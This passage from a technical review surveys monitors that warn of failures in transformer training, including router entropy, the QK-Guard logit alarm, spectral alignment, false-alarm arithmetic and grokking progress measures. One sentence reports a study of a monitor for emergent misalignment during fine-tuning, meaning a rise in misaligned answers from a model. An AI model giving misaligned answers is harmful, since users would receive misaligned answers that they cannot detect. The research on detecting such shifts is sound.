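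One proposed monitor is router entropy, the entropy of one token's expert probabilities, averaged over many tokens. With 128 experts, its maximum is 4.85 nats. When it approaches zero, one expert dominates each token's result even though six experts process the token. The softmax is then so saturated that the router can barely learn. Counting how many tokens each expert receives can miss this state, because the load would still be perfectly even if every expert were the near-certain choice for an equal share of the tokens.

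Routing can concentrate through a feedback loop in which training increases the lead of the expert that already has the highest score. A higher learning rate makes each increase larger. Smaller batches make the changes in the lead noisier. Their variance is inversely proportional to the batch size, so cutting the batch from 384 sequences to 24 multiplies the variance by 16. Developers often counteract concentration with a balancing loss, which adds a penalty for uneven use of the experts.

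The experiments broadly fit this account. Without a balancing loss, router entropy fell earlier and further at higher learning rates, and it stayed lower for the rest of training. With the loss, entropy dipped during the first 1,000 steps and then recovered in several runs, but it remained low at the highest learning rate, 0.05. At a learning rate of 0.01, entropy recovered with batches of 384 sequences but fell much lower later in training with batches of 96 or 24.

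These results show that router entropy responds to risky settings. They provide less evidence that it gives early warning, because Huang and colleagues don't report how many steps passed between a fall in entropy and a failure. A fixed threshold would also be hard to choose. In most of the finished models they examined, router entropy was between 78 and 94 percent of its maximum, but in DeepSeek-V4-Flash it was about 49 percent, and routing in the deepest layers was concentrated on a very narrow set of experts. The researchers leave open whether this is a stable feature of the design or an artifact of training.

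### Which module an alarm points to

Huang and colleagues hoped that the two monitors would also help engineers locate a fault. At step 15,000 of the run with the severe attention fault, router entropy differed from the healthy run by less than 0.6 percent, while the effective rank of the first-order part was about 13 percent lower. At two low learning rates, router entropy differed by about 16 percent between runs with and without the balancing loss, while the effective rank differed by less than 2 percent.

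Each monitor therefore responded mainly to changes in its own module. But the researchers planted a fault only in attention, so the test doesn't show whether a fault elsewhere in the network, such as in the feed-forward layers, could also set off the attention monitor.

Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One QK Channel, Many Sources*, give strong evidence that it could. They reproduced the collapse that Qiu and Yao had studied and traced it to the running totals that FlashAttention keeps as it works through the table of logits. When their code stored these totals in BF16, all six training runs of a small GPT-2 model collapsed within 1,400 steps. Neither of the two runs with 32-bit totals collapsed. Standard kernels already use 32-bit totals, so engineers are unlikely to meet this exact fault in them, but it is a useful test case because the researchers could switch it on and off and move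 it.

The first experiment tested which part of the network the error has to pass through to cause a collapse. At every step, the backward pass ran twice on the same batch, once with the fault and once without. One part of the network then received the clean gradient, and the rest received the faulty one. When the queries and keys received the clean gradient, none of the eight runs across four architectures collapsed. When only the feed-forward layers received it, seven of eight runs collapsed, and the eighth got stuck at a high loss.

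The next experiment left attention alone and rounded the weight gradients to four bits in the feed-forward layers or the value matrices. All four runs collapsed after the spectral norm of the query weights grew out of control. With QK normalization, none of four runs collapsed despite the rounding.

An engineer who saw the query weights growing in such a run would probably inspect the attention code and find nothing wrong with it. The alarm would correctly show how training was failing, but not where the error came from.

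### What lets an error in

The size of an error mattered less than whether its sign persisted from step to step. All five runs with the original attention error collapsed. When Xie and colleagues gave each entry of the error a random sign but kept its magnitude, none of four runs collapsed. When the original error was halved, all three runs still collapsed. These results fit the derivation by Huang and colleagues, in which biased errors add up and random ones largely cancel.

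It also explains why a reading from a single step can be uninformative. At one step, the original error and the version with random signs each changed the gradient of the query weights by 73.4 percent of its size. A monitor needs to compare steps or, like the 500-step window, let the errors accumulate before measuring them.

Xie and colleagues tested whether the growth of the query and key weights causes the collapse by interfering with that growth. They removed each update's component along the three directions that the current weights stretched most, then rescaled the remainder to the update's original size before applying it. The gradients still contained the four-bit rounding error. The largest singular value of the query weights peaked between 11.1 and 15.4 in the four treated runs, and none of those runs collapsed within 15,900 steps.

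The control runs removed an equally large component from other directions, and the largest singular value reached between 237 and 491. Two of these four runs collapsed within the same number of steps, and four further runs of this kind collapsed on a longer schedule. All four runs that only shrank the updates also collapsed. Because the comparison controls for the size of the change, it is some of the best evidence that a monitored quantity is part of the cause of a failure.

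Even so, the largest singular value is a poor warning sign. Its range in healthy runs overlapped with its range in runs that later collapsed. In runs with QK normalization that stayed stable for 60,000 steps, it reached 46.5, well above the level at which some runs without the normalization had collapsed.

### QK-Guard

Xie and colleagues therefore based their alarm on the attention logits. QK-Guard works as follows:

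1. Every 50 to 200 steps, the program runs the model on a fixed probe set of four text sequences.
2. For each query, it finds the largest attention logit. It averages these values within each layer and takes the highest layer average.
3. The first time this number exceeds 30, it switches on QK normalization for the rest of the run.

The threshold of 30 applies to an average, so it isn't comparable to the thresholds in the thousands from earlier studies, which apply to the single largest logit.

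The researchers chose the threshold on the small GPT-2 model with the attention fault, then used it unchanged on other architectures, on a 350-million-parameter model, and in runs that rounded all weight gradients to four bits. In the original setting, all six guarded runs switched to normalization in time and finished with a normal loss. In six pairs of runs with rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding token positions, every unguarded run collapsed and no guarded run did.

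The warning time varied. In two unguarded runs of the small model, the loss collapsed 550 and 100 steps after the guard fired in the matching guarded runs. With rotary embeddings, one alarm came at least 1,500 steps early, while the loss was still a healthy 3.47, and with the four-bit rounding, one came about 3,800 steps early. Because the logits grow so fast once they get out of control, raising the threshold from 30 to 1,000 in that last run delayed the alarm by only 1,200 steps, and the guard still prevented the collapse.

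The choice of response mattered more than the threshold. When the researchers cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value at the step where the guard would have fired, training still diverged. They also restarted from two checkpoints saved after the trouble had started, with reshuffled data and a fresh optimizer state, and both runs collapsed again. Scaling down the queries and keys whenever they could produce a logit above 30 worked as well as normalization.

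Soft-capping the logits at 30 also rescued all four runs in which it was tried. All four collapsed in a variant that kept the capped values but let the gradient pass as if there were no cap. The cap's weaker gradient for large logits, otherwise a drawback, therefore appears to have saved the runs, presumably by keeping the error from reaching the query and key weights.

QK-Guard also fired once in a run without a planted fault. This was a false alarm, because the unguarded twin crossed the threshold too and never collapsed. It did no harm, and the guarded run finished with a lower training loss, 3.35 compared with 3.58. Far more false alarms are acceptable from a guard with such a mild response than from one that stops the run.

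These experiments used models of up to 350 million parameters, much smaller than the one Huang and colleagues trained. The timing also depended on the hardware. With the work split across eight processors instead of two, the query weights still grew out of control, but the loss did not collapse within 20,000 steps. Xie and colleagues add that the guard would miss an error that acts only after the last attention layer, since it never passes through queries and keys. The rounding error in the final layer that Chen and colleagues linked to time-bomb spikes looks like such a case.

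### Spectral alignment

Another monitor looks at a layer's inputs as well as its weights. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training*, start from the idea that a healthy layer responds differently to different inputs. They compute spectral alignment in three steps:

1. For a chosen weight matrix, the program finds the input direction that the matrix stretches most. A few rounds of repeated multiplication, as in σReparam, are enough.
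2. It computes the cosine similarity between this direction and each input vector in a batch.
3. It plots the distribution of these values.

In a healthy layer, some values should be positive and others negative. If nearly all have the same sign, the layer pushes almost every input in the same direction. Qiu and colleagues argue that the updates then reinforce that direction, which makes the spectral norm grow until activations and gradients explode.

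They tested this in two failing runs, each with a stable counterpart. The first was a 12-layer GPT-2 model with the low-precision attention fault, and its loss exploded near step 11,000. By step 6,671, about 4,300 steps earlier, the average alignment in the second layer's key matrix had fallen below −0.2, while in the stable run it stayed near zero. The spectral norm of the same layer's weights, a simpler statistic, became visibly abnormal around step 8,000, roughly 1,300 steps after the alignment did.

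The second run trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model at a learning rate five times that of its stable counterpart. The average alignment in one feed-forward matrix reached about −0.2 by step 76, and the loss exploded at step 647.

Alignment has a practical advantage over norms because zero is a natural reference point for any layer. Qiu and colleagues note that a spectral norm of 7.5 was normal in the first experiment, while one of about 2.5 preceded failure in the second. An engineer might therefore be able to interpret alignment without a healthy run for comparison.

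However, the researchers chose which layer to examine in each failing run after seeing its spectral norm grow abnormally. An engineer with a live run would have to watch every layer, and two stable runs are too few to show how often a harmless layer becomes one-sided. The theory fits the measurements only loosely. It assumes that the inputs point almost exactly along the most stretched direction, but at a cosine of 0.2 the part of an input perpendicular to that direction is about five times as large as the part along it. The one-sided distribution may still be a good warning sign, but the proof doesn't explain why it appears so early.

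### A forecast before the first step

Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability*, try to predict divergence before training begins. The method takes its name from the Koopman operator, a mathematical tool for describing a nonlinear system with linear equations. It needs one forward pass through the untrained network:

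1. The program records about 2,000 token vectors before and after each layer.
2. It rescales them so that they vary equally in all directions.
3. For each layer, it finds the matrix that best predicts the vectors after the layer from those before it.
4. It computes the matrix's eigenvalues and counts the share whose absolute value lies between 0.90 and 1.05.

Kim and colleagues call the share of eigenvalues near 1 the near-unit mass. An eigenvalue near 1 means the layer passes on a disturbance at about the same strength. If most eigenvalues are near 1, the network barely dampens noise from the optimizer, which should make training riskier at high learning rates. Computing the near-unit mass takes about three seconds per layer.

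On a synthetic memory task, the near-unit mass separated diverging from stable runs with a score of 0.995, which is the probability that a randomly chosen diverging run has a higher value than a randomly chosen stable one. This is much less impressive than it looks, because simply flagging every network without normalization layers would have scored about 0.989. Of the 214 runs, 84 had no normalization layers, and 81 of those diverged. None of the 130 runs with normalization did.

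The score also can't depend on the learning rate, because the program computes it from the untrained weights. An engineer therefore can't use it to find a safe learning rate for a given network or to detect a fault that appears during training. Its predicted probabilities of divergence differ from the observed rates by about 28 percentage points on average. Kim and colleagues also point out an exception for methods that start each layer close to doing nothing. These methods put nearly all eigenvalues at 1, but training is often stable.

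They then added a penalty during training that pushes the eigenvalues out of the risky range. In small networks without normalization, it cut the number of diverging runs from 16 of 24 to 3. Other penalties that used the same amount of compute left 11 to 13. The full penalty also suppresses eigenvalues above 1.05. When the researchers used only the part that targets the near-unit mass, 10 runs still diverged, barely fewer than with the other penalties. The evidence that the near-unit mass itself causes divergence is therefore weak.

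The full penalty also reduced divergence in more ordinary models. In language models of 25 to 125 million parameters with normalization, trained on real text, the number of runs that diverged fell from 11 of 72 to 3. At 350 million parameters, on synthetic text, 3 of 24 runs diverged instead of 6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kim and colleagues also profiled the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, but only after training, so the method has not been tested for forecasting at that scale.

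## Lead time, false alarms and thresholds

An alarm's lead time is the number of training steps between the alarm and the event it warns of. Spectral alignment changed about 4,300 steps before a loss explosion, and the weight updates that Huang and colleagues monitored changed about 4,000 steps before the loss rose. To judge whether an alarm is useful, an engineer also needs to know how many failures it misses and how often it is false, meaning that no failure follows within a stated window.

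### What a warning has to show

A useful alarm should meet five conditions:

- Its designers choose the statistic, the layer and the threshold before looking at the runs that test it.
- It goes off early enough for the planned response.
- It misses few failures.
- It raises few false alarms.
- It does better than a similar alarm on the loss, which every run already logs.

The lead time an alarm needs depends on who or what responds to it. A few steps can be enough for a program that adjusts the learning rate automatically. The loss monitor in *K2-Horizon* runs only every 30 minutes, so an alarm on the same schedule would need at least half an hour of lead time.

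Researchers also have to report false alarms along with misses, because an alarm that is always on never misses a failure.

Most of the reported lead times come from experiments that could not measure both lead time and the false-alarm rate. Several used planted faults, which can be more severe and more regular than natural ones. Many used small models and very few runs. Qiu and colleagues, for example, had two stable runs for comparison. Even if an alarm never goes off in either, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 78 percent per run, at the 95 percent confidence level.

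Selective reporting is another problem. Suppose a researcher tries 20 useless, independent statistics, each with a 5 percent chance of seeming to move before a failure. The chance that at least one looks promising is 64 percent. A large model has dozens of layers and several statistics per layer, so a search after the failure will often find one that seemed to move beforehand. Papers that report only the statistic that worked give readers no way to correct for this.

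### A test on held-out spikes

*What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* comes closest to meeting all five conditions. Karlov and Kravatskiy trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 97, a task on which the loss sometimes spikes after becoming very low. They used four training configurations, with four runs of each to choose the alarm rules and four more to test them. Each run lasted 8,000 updates.

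The researchers defined a spike as starting when the loss over the next 10 updates was at least ten times its median over the previous 200. An alarm counted as a success if it came within the 500 updates before a spike. For each rule, they set the threshold on the first group of runs so that the rule raised at most 2 false alarms per 10,000 updates. They then applied the same threshold to the other runs, which had 23 spikes.

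Their main statistic measures how complex the recent history of the loss is:

1. The program takes the logarithm of the loss at the last 500 updates and rescales these values to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. It treats every stretch of 20 consecutive values as one point in a 20-dimensional space, which gives 481 points.
3. For each point, it finds the 20 nearest points among those that share no values with it.
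4. It estimates how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance.

If the points lie along a curve, doubling the distance about doubles the number of neighbours. If they lie on a surface, it about quadruples the number. The dimension is the exponent of this growth, so it is 1 for a curve and 2 for a surface. With *n* points, *k* neighbours per point and rᵢⱼ as the distance from point *i* to its *j*-th neighbour, the estimate is

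- dimension = [*n*(*k* − 1) − 1] / Σᵢ Σⱼ log(rᵢₖ / rᵢⱼ)

where *j* runs from 1 to *k* − 1. A regular oscillation gives a value near 1, even if its shape is complicated, because the position in the cycle determines everything else. Random noise gives a much higher value. The alarm went off when the estimate fell to 6.31 or below, which means that the loss had become unusually regular.

The researchers compared this with roughness, a much simpler statistic. It is the standard deviation of the step-to-step changes in the log loss, divided by the standard deviation of the log loss. Low roughness also triggers an alarm. The table shows the results for these two statistics and four others on the held-out runs.

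| Statistic | Spikes caught, out of 23 | False alarms per 10,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Roughness of the loss | 23 | 2.44 |
| Minimum loss since the last check | 23 | 2.34 |
| Dimension estimate from the loss | 22 | 2.44 |
| Minimum gradient norm | 22 | 2.34 |
| Minimum attention entropy | 15 | 1.59 |
| Maximum attention logit | 4 | 1.70 |

Roughness and the minimum loss did as well as the dimension estimate. The difference between catching 22 and 23 spikes is too small to matter. A rule that catches 88 percent of spikes in the long run would catch all 23 about 5 percent of the time.

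The two attention statistics did worse than the loss. An alarm that went off at random 1.59 times per 10,000 updates would catch about two of the 23 spikes. Attention entropy caught 15, so it did contain some information, but the maximum attention logit caught four, barely more than chance would explain. Earlier research linked this type of spike to growth in the final layer's weights, so attention may have had little to do with it. The logit result shows that an alarm designed for one kind of failure can miss another almost entirely, not that attention logits are useless in general.

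The reported false-alarm rates are all multiples of about 0.106, which implies that the roughness rule raised about 23 false alarms, one for every spike it caught. Its false-alarm rate was somewhat above the limit of 2 used to set the threshold, but the difference could be due to chance.

This test is good evidence that a rule fixed in advance can predict spikes in a small transformer, but weaker evidence about large runs. Its spikes were at least tenfold increases in the loss, whereas the K2 Team's detector counted a rise from 0.89 to 1.07. The success count also doesn't distinguish an alarm 450 updates early from one just before the spike. The test gives little reason to add internal statistics for this kind of failure. The best of them, a rule based on the weight norm, caught all 23 spikes at 2.34 false alarms per 10,000 updates, the same result as with the minimum loss.

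### Warnings from public training logs

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on real runs that other people had logged. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, they selected 100 failed runs and matched each with two healthy ones from the same source. The failures included losses that jumped and didn't recover, rewards that collapsed in reinforcement learning, and models that moved too far from their starting point, as measured by KL divergence.

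Each monitor checked a run at up to four points and could raise one alarm. Its threshold, set on data from other sources, allowed one false alarm per five healthy runs. A rule for loss spikes caught 17 percent of the failures, and a rule for the gradient norm 30 percent. The best monitor, a statistical model that combined many features of the logged curves, caught 41 percent. Language models that also read each run's settings and code caught between 22 and 36 percent.

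A simple threshold on KL divergence did better, at 51 percent, but Zhao and colleagues excluded it from the comparison because they had used KL divergence to label 38 of the failures. The threshold's score therefore partly reflects how those failures were labeled.

The gradient norm's result can be consistent with the K2 Team's finding that it gives almost no warning. The K2 Team tried to predict when a brief spike would begin, while Zhao and colleagues tried to predict whether a run would fail at any later point. A high gradient norm could indicate that a run is risky without indicating when it will fail.

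Stopping every run that the best monitor flagged would have saved an average of 20 percent of the training budget per failed run, but wasted 17 percent per healthy run. At these rates, automatic stopping saves compute overall only if more than about 46 percent of all runs are going to fail.

These logs mostly contain losses, rewards and gradient norms, so the test shows little about attention entropy or the shape of weight updates. It does show how much harder prediction becomes outside a controlled experiment. At 2 percent of the budget before the failure, the best monitor ranked a failing run above a healthy one about 74 percent of the time. At 10 percent before the failure, this fell to 67 percent.

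A monitor can also be accurate without being early. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tested a monitor meant to detect a rise in misaligned answers during fine-tuning. In 24 held-out runs, both the measured and the predicted rate of such answers crossed the danger threshold of 6 percent. The alarm came before the measured crossing in four of these runs, at the crossing in 16 and after it in four, so the median lead time was zero.

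### How many alarms are true

The value of an alarm depends heavily on how often the event occurs. Suppose the roughness rule worked equally well in a large run, with the same rate of 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 steps. A run of 210,000 steps, the length of the first phase of the largest *K2-Horizon* model, would have about 51 false alarms.

Those 51 false alarms are tolerable if the run has many real spikes. The final branch of that phase had 83, so if the rule caught all of them, about 62 percent of its alarms would be true. The false alarms would also do little harm if the program responded by restarting from the latest checkpoint. With a checkpoint every 250 steps, each restart would lose an average of 125 steps, so 51 unnecessary restarts would waste about 3 percent of the run.

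Now suppose the run contains only one event of interest. There would still be 51 false alarms, so even if the rule never missed an event, at most about 2 percent of its alarms would be real. An engineer who investigated every alarm would have to work through dozens of false ones to find the real one, and might well stop taking the alarms seriously before then.

For half of the alarms to be true in this case, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 50 times lower, or one per 210,000 steps. Even verifying that rate would be hard, because a developer would need about 630,000 uneventful steps without an alarm, or three full runs of this length, to show with 95 percent confidence that a rule meets it.

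Requiring several abnormal readings in a row, as the K2 Team's loss monitor does, can reduce false alarms, but it doesn't necessarily give earlier warnings. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested the idea on failures during text generation, not training. Requiring 16 or 64 flagged tokens in a row allowed a lower threshold within the false-alarm limit, so the monitor flagged more tokens. The first alarm still came no earlier, because it had to wait for the whole sequence.

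### Thresholds on other models

These calculations assume that a threshold chosen on one run still works on another. Sometimes it stops working partway through a single run. When the K2 Team changed the training data of its largest model, the average loss rose from 0.88 to 1.10, and it was still about 1.01 after 50,000 steps. The team's monitor was set to raise a mild alert after five consecutive losses above 0.95, with at least one above 0.99. Without adjustment, this alert would have gone off almost constantly on the new data.

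No single maximum attention logit reliably signals divergence. Researchers have linked divergence to maximum logits above 10,000, 4,000 or 1,800, depending on the cause and on when they measured. But *Muon-RT* (Das, Verma and Mishra, 2026) reports a maximum of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a widely used model that works normally. Between 26 and 28 of its attention heads exceeded 100, the threshold at which Kimi K2's developers clipped logits.

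The large values came from attention-sink heads, where biases (constants that the model adds to every query and key) push up the logits. During fine-tuning with three optimizers, the maximum logit stayed within 1 percent of its starting value. An alarm set at 4,000 would have been on throughout, even though nothing was wrong.

Ordinary variation can still trigger a false alarm when each head's threshold is based on its own past logits, though this avoids a permanent one. Das and colleagues used such thresholds when they tested QK-Clip, setting each one 10 percent above the head's largest logit in the first 10 steps. In one 252-step run, heads exceeded their thresholds eight times, possibly with repeats by the same head, although logits did not grow overall in the runs without clipping.

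Another proposed threshold concerns the lengths of the keys. Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, defines a concentration ratio for each head. For a text of *L* tokens with keys kⱼ, it is

- μ = *L* × (largest ‖kⱼ‖²) / (sum of all ‖kⱼ‖²)

The ratio is 1 if all the keys have the same length and *L* if all but one have zero length. In a text of 1,024 tokens, a single key about 2.2 times as long as the others gives a ratio of 5. Lee suggests 5 as a warning threshold because attention in a head with a much higher ratio may be concentrated on a few positions. Computing the ratio requires only one maximum and one sum per head, so logging it would take little compute.

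Lee measured the ratio in 5,888 heads from 16 finished models. The average was 1.5, and 99.8 percent of heads were at or below 5. The main outlier was OPT-350m, where one head reached 26. OPT's developers had documented training instabilities, so the high value may be related to them. But a larger OPT model stayed below 6, and about five heads in three ordinary GPT-2 models were above the threshold.

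Lee chose the threshold after seeing these models and left testing it during training to future work. The study contains no failing run with a healthy counterpart, so it provides no estimate of lead time or of the share of failures the threshold would catch. Untrained models also have a ratio of about 1.5, so a normal value shows only that the keys have similar lengths, not that training is going well.

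Karlov and Kravatskiy tested directly whether thresholds transfer, though on deliberate changes to training rather than failures. They fitted a detector based on their dimension estimate to one small digit classifier and applied it unchanged in ten settings. It detected 26 of 87 changes and raised false alarms in 10 of 58 comparison runs. A simpler measure of variation around the trend detected 85 of 87, with 9 false alarms. The dimension estimate transferred poorly even though it doesn't depend on the units or scale of the logged number, so removing the scale isn't enough to make a threshold transferable. The simpler measure's results show that some thresholds do transfer, at least between similar small networks.

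### Predicting a healthy run

An engineer could compare a run with a prediction of how it should look instead of using a fixed threshold. Huang and colleagues based the prediction on a matching healthy run of the same size. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to base it on a much smaller model.

Loss curves from models of different sizes usually differ in level and length. The researchers divided each curve by its final loss and plotted it against the fraction of training completed. Under the right conditions, the curves then lay almost on top of one another. The researchers call this overlap "collapse". It is a sign of healthy training and is unrelated to attention entropy collapse.

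The models need the same learning-rate schedule and the same number of training tokens per parameter. They also need the same AdamW timescale, which is roughly the fraction of the run over which the optimizer averages its updates:

- timescale = batch size / (learning rate × weight decay × total tokens)

Batch size is measured in tokens, and weight decay controls how strongly AdamW shrinks the weights. For the largest *K2-Horizon* model, the timescale was about 0.22, or 22% of the run.

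A run's final loss is unknown until the run ends, so Bergsma and colleagues choose the divisor that best aligns the large model's curve with the small model's between 25 and 50 percent of training. After that, a growing gap between the curves suggests a fault. But a fault already present during the alignment period could distort the comparison.

The method helped explain a real fault in a 1.8-billion-parameter model. The smoothed loss visibly rose only after 90 percent of training, but the gap from a 500-million-parameter reference began near 60 percent, about 125 billion tokens earlier. The start of the gap coincided with a restart on a different set of processors, and the team traced the fault to code that computed the loss incorrectly at certain batch sizes per processor. After they fixed the code and restarted from an earlier point, the loss followed the reference.

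This is one of the few long lead times for a fault that nobody planted. Training the smaller reference model also takes only about 8 percent as much compute, at the same number of tokens per parameter. But the team set no threshold for the gap in advance and seems to have dated the fault after noticing the late rise in the loss, so it isn't clear that the gap would have triggered an alarm at 60 percent.

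Healthy runs can also depart from the reference. In the larger models trained on 234 tokens per parameter, the training loss fell further than expected near the end, while the loss on held-out text remained as expected. These runs would have set off an alarm for any departure, but not one limited to unexpectedly high losses.

The K2 Team found similar agreement at a much larger scale. Four of its models, with 3.7 to 36 billion parameters, followed nearly the same normalized curve over 22 trillion tokens. One was a mixture-of-experts model, and the smallest had more than eight times as many tokens per parameter as the 32-billion-parameter model. The curves may therefore agree even when the strict matching conditions are not fully met. However, the 7-billion-parameter model followed the common curve despite more than 500 spikes across its kept and erased branches. Because a run can have many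 short failures and still follow the normal curve, this method is better suited to detecting slow faults than sudden ones.

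## Internal statistics before abrupt changes in capability

A model can gain or lose a particular ability while its loss closely follows the expected curve. When the change is abrupt, most of it happens within a small fraction of training. Researchers often call such changes phase transitions, a term borrowed loosely from physics. Nothing is wrong with the run during such a change, so early-warning alarms designed for broken runs may miss it.

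### Jumps that come from the score

A score can jump even when the model is changing gradually. Suppose a task has ten-token answers and the grader accepts only completely correct ones. If the model gets each token right independently with the same probability, the share of correct answers is that probability raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per token | Answers fully correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
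| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a metric gives credit only when every token in an answer is correct, the score can stay near zero for a long time and then climb quickly, even while accuracy per token rises steadily. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) cites an argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that some well-known jumps in model abilities are partly products of these all-or-nothing metrics.

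A pass-or-fail threshold can also create a long delay between fitting the training data and doing well on new data. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (2023) demonstrates this with a single linear layer, where an answer counts as correct once its error is small enough. If D is the difference between the model's weights and the ideal weights, and Σ describes how the inputs vary, then

- loss = DᵀΣD

The training loss uses the Σ of the training sample, which can differ a lot from the true Σ when the sample is small. If the training inputs have only a hundredth of the true variance in one direction, an error in that direction adds a hundredth as much to the training loss as to the loss on new data. Both losses shrink smoothly, but the training loss can fall below the threshold while the loss on new data is still a hundred times too large. Accuracy on new data therefore jumps much later than training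 accuracy, although the model never learns a new way to solve the task.

To show that a jump in capability is real, researchers must also see it in a continuous measure, such as the probability of the right answer. The evidence is even stronger if a new mechanism appears inside the network and removing it also removes the ability.

### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that helps a model continue repeated text. If a passage has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and the word "Ada" comes up again, the head makes "Lovelace" more likely as the next word. It depends on another head in an earlier layer:

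1. The earlier head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Lovelace" now also carries the information that "Ada" came just before.
2. When "Ada" appears again, the induction head looks for positions with that information and attends to "Lovelace".
3. It raises the probability of the word it finds there.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied how induction heads form in transformers with up to 13 billion parameters (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). In the larger models, the heads appeared early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and the loss curve had a small bump at the same time. The models also became much better at using earlier text, as measured by the difference between the loss at the 500th token of a passage and the loss at the 50th. This measure is continuous, so pass-or-fail scoring can't explain the sudden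 improvement.

The attention pattern and the new ability appeared together, so the pattern gave little or no warning. The head that attends to the previous token is a better candidate for a precursor, because the induction head can't work without it. But that head also helps predict common word pairs, and a one-layer model can learn one without forming an induction head. An engineer who saw a previous-token head would know that an induction head had become possible, but not whether one would form.

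A similar sequence occurs in masked language models, which learn to fill in missing words. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), these models can develop an attention pattern that follows syntax within a short stretch of training, after learning simpler correlations.

Attention grows sharper in these cases because the model is learning. The attention entropy of an induction head can fall as far as it does in an entropy collapse, so researchers can't tell from entropy alone whether the model is gaining a new skill or training is starting to fail.

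### Grokking and its progress measures

Power, Burda and colleagues described grokking in 2022 in small networks that learned arithmetic and similar tasks. According to Wang's *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026), during grokking training accuracy usually becomes nearly perfect while test accuracy remains at chance, and much later test accuracy suddenly jumps to perfect.

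A common example is addition modulo 113, in which the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network is trained on some of them and tested on the rest. It can memorize the training pairs, but it needs a general method to answer the others correctly.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer does modular addition. The network represents each number as a set of angles, using sines and cosines at a few frequencies. It adds the angles with trigonometric identities and reads the answer from the result. This works because angles wrap around, as sums do in modular addition and hours do on a clock face.

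Knowing the method allowed the researchers to define two measures of progress toward it:

- Restricted loss keeps only the parts of the output at the important frequencies. It falls as the general method improves.
- Excluded loss removes those parts and measures the loss on the training examples. It rises as the network depends less on memorization.

In the main run, the network memorized the training pairs within about 1,400 steps. It then gradually learned the general method until about step 9,400, while the test loss was still high. The test loss dropped between about steps 9,400 and 14,000, as the network discarded what it had memorized and its weights shrank. The progress measures therefore changed thousands of steps before the test loss dropped.

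This is the clearest evidence that an abrupt change in ability can follow a long, gradual build-up. But the researchers could define the measures only after analyzing the inner workings of a network that had already learned the task. The same approach can't warn of an ability whose mechanism nobody knows yet, unless a similar model has developed it before.

### Warnings that don't need the answer

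Other researchers have looked for signs of grokking in statistics that don't depend on a known mechanism. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* describes two earlier findings about the training loss. Thilak and colleagues (2022) saw loss spikes when the weight norm of the final layer levelled off after growing rapidly, and accuracy on new data often improved at those points. Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues (2024) used oscillations in the loss early in training to predict which runs would later generalize. This is harder than finding a statistic that changes before grokking, because it also requires identifying runs that will never grok.

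*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) gives lead times for a statistic called the commutator defect. It compares the weights after training on batch A and then batch B with the weights after training on B and then A. If *g* is the gradient on a batch, *H* the Hessian and η the learning rate, the two results differ by about

- η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

In a region with no curvature, the order of the steps makes no difference, so the defect is zero. A large defect means that a step on one batch strongly changes the gradient on the other.

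The paper tested the defect on SCAN, a task in which a network translates simple commands into sequences of actions. Of 13 runs at five learning rates, 12 grokked, and in 11 of those the defect rose before grokking. At a learning rate of 0.001, grokking took about 1,700 steps and the warning came about 900 steps before it. At 0.00001, grokking took about 115,000 steps and the warning came about 112,000 steps before it.

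These lead times are much longer than those of most alarms for loss spikes, but only one run failed to grok, which is far too few to estimate how often the defect rises without later generalization. In the slowest runs, the alarm also came after just 2.6 percent of the time to grokking, so an engineer would have learned very little about when grokking would happen.

The paper also fits a formula for the lead time:

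- lead time = 0.149 × (steps until grokking)^1.18

For runs that take more than about 39,000 steps to grok, this formula predicts an alarm before training starts. It may describe the general trend, but an engineer couldn't use it to set a schedule for slow runs. Even for faster runs, an engineer can use an alarm to forecast grokking only if the relationship holds for the new task.

*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) reports a more serious limitation. Curvature again rose before generalization, but the geometric signals did not predict which arithmetic operations a network would grok. The size of the defect distinguished these operations from the others only in hindsight.

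The same paper found that the largest singular values of the query and key weights were nearly equal shortly before the transition, and that one then came to dominate. In a large run, an engineer could mistake this for the dominance of a few singular values that accompanies malignant entropy collapse. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) describes both grokking and the formation of new circuits as consequences of gaps between the singular values of recent weight updates. If that is right, a monitor like the one Huang and colleagues built for attention faults could also respond when a healthy model learns something new.

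### When a run groks and whether it does

There is a stronger case that the weight norm is part of the cause of grokking. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* controls the norm and measures how changing it shifts when grokking happens. This is better evidence than seeing the norm fall during an ordinary run, where something else could cause both the fall and the new ability.

A factor that controls when an abrupt change happens may not determine whether it happens. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) attributes grokking primarily to a mismatch between the regions of low loss on training data and on new data, so weights that fit the training data may not work well on new data. When the regions are fully aligned, the model generalizes without a long delay. A second factor governs how training moves through the regions. The paper also gives counterexamples, from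 the task setup in which grokking first appeared, where several common indicators were not enough to predict it.

The two accounts are compatible. The weight norm could affect how quickly a network changes from a memorizing solution to a general one, while the data and the task determine whether that change is needed. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) found that grokking on addition modulo 113 occurs only in an intermediate band of training settings. An indicator that works well inside that band could easily give false alarms outside it.

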